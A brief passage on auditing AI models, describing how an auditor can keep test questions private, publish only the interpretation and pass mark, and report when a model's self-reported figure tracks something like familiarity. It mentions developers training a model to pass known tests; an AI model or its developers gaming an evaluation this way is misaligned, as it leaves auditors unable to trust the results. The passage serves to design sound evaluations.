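If the auditor fixes the tests in advance, a developer that knows them can train the model to pass. To make this harder, the auditor can publish the interpretation being tested and the pass mark but keep the questions private, and include some situations unlike those in the developer's training. If the model's reported figure fails the test of the registered interpretation but closely tracks something else, such as familiarity, the auditor should report the failure and treat the new interpretation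 as a guess to test on fresh questions.
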